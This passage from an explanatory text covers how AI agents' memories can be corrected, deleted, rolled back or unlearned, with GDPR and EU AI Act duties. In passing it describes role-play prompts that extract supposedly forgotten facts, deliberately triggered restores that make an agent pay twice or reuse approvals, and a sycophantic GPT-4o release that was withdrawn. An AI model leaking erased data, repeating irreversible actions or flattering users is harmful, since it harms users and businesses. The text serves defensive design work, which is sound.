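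Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems with 135 requests to forget something, placed in 50 long synthetic conversations. To pass, a system had to have stored the fact, remove it, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and resist attempts to extract what it had removed. No system passed on more than 1.5% of requests, and most never passed. Simple tricks could still extract the fact from some systems, while others deleted far more than the user had asked. The standard is strict, since one leak under a role-playing prompt counts as failure. An office that only wants to stop using the wrong refund period could accept a lower standard, but a request to forget 90 days still shouldn't delete the rest of the refund policy.

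Other records can also reveal a deleted fact without stating it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, each with a trail of ordinary messages from which a reader could infer it. After they deleted the message stating the secret and everything derived from it, a model shown the remaining trail could still infer the secret 85–99% of the time. After ten more deletions chosen by a model, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would always have been enough.

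The assistants answered fewer questions than these figures suggest, because their searches often missed part of the trail. With one simple memory design, they answered 57–60% of the questions after the first deletion, while 96–99% remained answerable from what was stored. An assistant that no longer mentions something may therefore still have it in memory. The researchers made each trail redundant, with about 16 separate combinations of messages that gave the secret away, so most real facts should be easier to remove. But the refund mistake also left a trail. If the assistant deletes the note and later reads its five promises to customers, it could reasonably conclude that the company allows 90 days.

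### Recording what came from what

To correct the staff guide, the assistant has to know that the guide depends on the note. For that it needs a derivation log, which records the earlier texts that went into each new one. *Memlineage* uses a log like this to block risky actions, but software can also follow such a log forwards from a false note to find everything that needs repair.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without such a log. They deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool it depended on, in six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. Afterward, 69.8–94.3% of the affected material was still available, and 92.4–99.7% of the later actions they examined relied on invalidated information. PASB similarly found, on a smaller scale, that asking the agent to correct or delete a note only slightly reduced later failures.

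MemoRepair, the system that Zhao and colleagues propose, first withdraws everything derived from the bad source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and puts a rebuilt text or procedure back into use only if it passes a check. This left no invalidated material available, but that result follows from the design, because the experiment assumed a complete log. After corrections, the system returned only 45.1% of the repairable items to use on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other. That is probably worth it for the refund rule, because a staff guide that is missing for a day does less harm than one that promises customers 60 extra days.

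Repairing only the original memory may achieve little. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned new procedures from earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every procedure derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

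#### How much to log

The safest rule is to log everything the model could see when it wrote a text, since any of it might have influenced the text. But this links the text to many things it doesn't depend on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. The assistant could see the 90-day note when it wrote the guide's chapter on parking, but the chapter doesn't depend on the note. A log of support wouldn't link the two, but it is harder to keep because a person or model has to judge what each sentence depends on, and a wrong judgment can leave a bad sentence in place.

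Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, worked out what the cautious rule costs. If people ask the assistant to forget a random share *q* of messages, and a note was written with *n* messages in view, the note survives only if none of those *n* was forgotten:

chance of survival = (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 1% of messages forgotten, a note based on four messages should survive 96% of the time, and one based on 130 should survive 27% of the time. The measured results fit these predictions fairly well. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived notes when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarized whole sessions. Notes written from fewer messages also led to better answers before anything was deleted. An assistant that may have to undo its notes should therefore write them from a few messages at a time, and rebuild the large summaries when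 it needs them.

The LinEra system also makes deletion final. It encrypts each note with a key that depends on the keys of everything the note came from, so destroying one note's key also makes every note derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. An attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered 70 of 71 supposedly forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion and none with LinEra. A user wants this for a leaked address, but it goes too far for a false refund rule, because the company may need the old note to explain why it paid a customer on day 60.

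### Trial periods and expiry dates

A trial period lowers *c*, the harm each use can do. The assistant saves the new refund period but can't yet pay anyone based on it. If this reduces *c* from 5 to 2, the threshold for an error that lasts 100 uses falls from 83% to 67%.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a refund as its example. A support agent looks up an order and drafts a note that the customer is eligible. The note is tentative at first, and the software blocks the payment until it has checked the note's evidence, its dates, whether it conflicts with existing notes, and whether anything it was based on is being withdrawn. If the note later proves false, the software revokes it, sets aside the summaries built on it until it can rebuild them, and reverses any actions it can. It logs the rest, such as a refund already paid, as effects it can't undo.

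Across five models and 90 test cases, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to a harmful action. The team wrote the cases to cover the failures that MemTX targets, so the result is evidence that the design works as intended, but not that it covers every failure. Even the strictest form of the block on payments checks only that the store holds at least one fully approved note, not that the payment relies on that note. A company would want to check both for refunds.

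As with Wikipedia edits, the fact that a note has gone unchallenged is weak evidence that it is correct unless someone who would notice a mistake has read it. The trial should therefore end when whoever is responsible for refunds confirms the note.

An expiry date limits *D*. If the assistant drops a note after 20 uses unless somebody confirms it, a mistake that would have lasted 100 uses lasts at most 20, and the threshold falls from 83% to 50%. But people have to confirm true notes too, and if they don't, *T* falls as well. The date should therefore depend on how quickly the fact is likely to change. Spencer's benchmark sorts facts into five classes, from permanent to ephemeral, and an assistant could use similar classes. A note that a release has moved to this Friday can expire on Saturday, and somebody might review the note on the refund period once a year. The assistant has no reason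 to keep asking somebody whether she is still vegetarian.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of the whole memory at one moment. Rolling back to one needs no derivation log, so it is attractive when nobody knows how far a mistake has spread. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

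In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes a snapshot at every change and lets a user ask for an earlier one in ordinary language, as in "go back to before the Paris trip". They tested whether the assistant then answered questions as if it had never seen what came later. One small model scored 36.1% after a restore, compared with 19.3% when it saw the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but removing the information is the more dependable method.

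Finding the right snapshot was the weak point. On the same set of conversations, the system's first choice was correct for only 20.5% of requests, and the right one was among its top five for 38.9%. Before restoring anything, the system should at least show the user the snapshot's date and the changes she would lose.

Those losses can be large. If the refund mistake is ten working days old and the assistant saves 20 shared notes a day, restoring the memory from the day before the mistake discards about 200 notes to remove one. ChronoMem also deletes the later versions after a restore, so the company couldn't recover the good notes. A better procedure would set the later notes aside and reapply those that don't depend on the mistake.

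Restoring a snapshot can also bring back something that people deleted for good reason. If Chloe had the assistant erase a note about her health last week, restoring a snapshot from two weeks ago would bring the note back. Lin and colleagues therefore define a proper rollback as the old state with all later deletions and access restrictions applied, so the restore must not erase the list of deletions.

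#### When a restore repeats an action

If the assistant pays a refund and then returns to a state from before the payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a coding agent connected to simulated services. The agent duplicated an irreversible action after all ten restores, and in none of ten runs without a restore. Banks and other services normally catch repeated requests by their reference number. This works when a program repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes a fresh request with a new number, so the service treats it as new. The researchers warn that somebody could deliberately trigger a restore to be paid twice. A restore can also revive a single-use approval, which a dishonest employee could then apply to something the manager never approved. Both attempts to do this succeeded when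 the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when it kept its own list of used approvals.

These are small tests of one setup, but the logic applies to any agent that can act and be restored. The record of payments, messages and used approvals must be stored outside the memory the company restores, and the assistant must check it before acting again. Zheng and colleagues propose software that does this but haven't built it yet.

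### Undoing training

If a developer has trained the 90 days into a model's weights, three methods remain.

| Method | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the weights | Everything the model has learned since | Good feedback goes too |
| Remove an adapter | Everything that adapter learned | It works only if the lesson is in no other weights |
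| Machine unlearning | Ideally, only the chosen content | The content may come back |

Restoring a checkpoint is the most reliable of the three methods, and OpenAI used it to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The more often a developer updates its model, the more updates it loses by going back. A developer that releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor does, would lose about five updates by going back one day. Removing an adapter that served only one user or company discards much less, because the shared weights never changed. In both cases, the developer must also remove the bad conversation from its training data, or the model will learn the same correction again in the next round of training.

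Machine unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Only retraining without the data guarantees that result, but this is usually too expensive, so most methods approximate it. Ding and colleagues review evidence that casts doubt on unlearning. In one study, rephrasing a question recovered a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned, which suggests that the training had suppressed the usual answer but left the knowledge in place. A theoretical result shows that when training has several stages, the outcome of unlearning depends on their order, so a developer would need the full training history to match a model that never saw the data. Another study found that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a test meant to verify its removal.

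Unlearning can still be useful, because suppressing the answer may be enough to stop a model from offering 90 days in reply to ordinary questions. It isn't enough to protect a secret that somebody will try to extract. In either case, the developer should test the model with reworded questions, and again after the next update. The developer should also check the assistant's notes and connected documents, because a model that has unlearned the 90-day figure can read it again in the staff guide.

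### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a controller erase their personal data without undue delay on specific grounds. For example, the controller may no longer need the data, may have used them unlawfully, or may have relied on consent that the person has withdrawn and have no other legal basis for using them. The controller can refuse if it needs the data for certain purposes, such as a legal claim or a legal obligation. The article has applied since May 25, 2018, and a controller normally has a month to respond to a request.

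Like the release day, the refund period isn't personal data, so Article 17 doesn't cover the 90-day rule. It can cover a note that names the customer who wrote the email, or one that says "Ben, in his first week, said that releases go out on Tuesday", because a record of who supplied a claim is often personal data about that person. Ben couldn't have the note erased merely because it embarrasses him, but he has a reasonable case once the company has settled the release day and no longer needs to know who got it wrong. The company could then replace his name with "a new employee".

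Article 17 makes no exception for summaries, old versions or backups that still identify the person, so a version history that nobody can alter conflicts with the right to erasure, even though it is ideal for working out what went wrong. The company can avoid the conflict by recording that it deleted a note, and when, without keeping the content. Model weights are a harder case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to assess each model individually. If people can extract someone's data from a model, the developer can't assume that deleting that person's chats is enough.

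### The duty to control feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses a different problem, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on the market or into service must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

An assistant that answers questions about releases and refunds isn't high-risk under the Act, but one intended to evaluate workers, or to assign tasks based on their behavior or personal traits, generally is. Suppose such an assistant has saved Chloe's remark that Ben misses deadlines. It stops giving him urgent work, so he can't meet any deadlines, and its next assessment notes that he has no record of meeting them. Article 15 is aimed at feedback loops like this one. It is less clear whether an assistant "continues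 to learn" in the Act's sense if its weights are fixed and only its notes grow. The loop works the same way whether the weights or the notes change, so a developer would be wise to assume that such an assistant does continue to learn.

The Act's original timetable applied this duty from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as employment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A developer needs to check which timetable is in force for its product. The GDPR already applies, so if Ben learns of the note about his deadlines, he can ask the company to correct or erase it.
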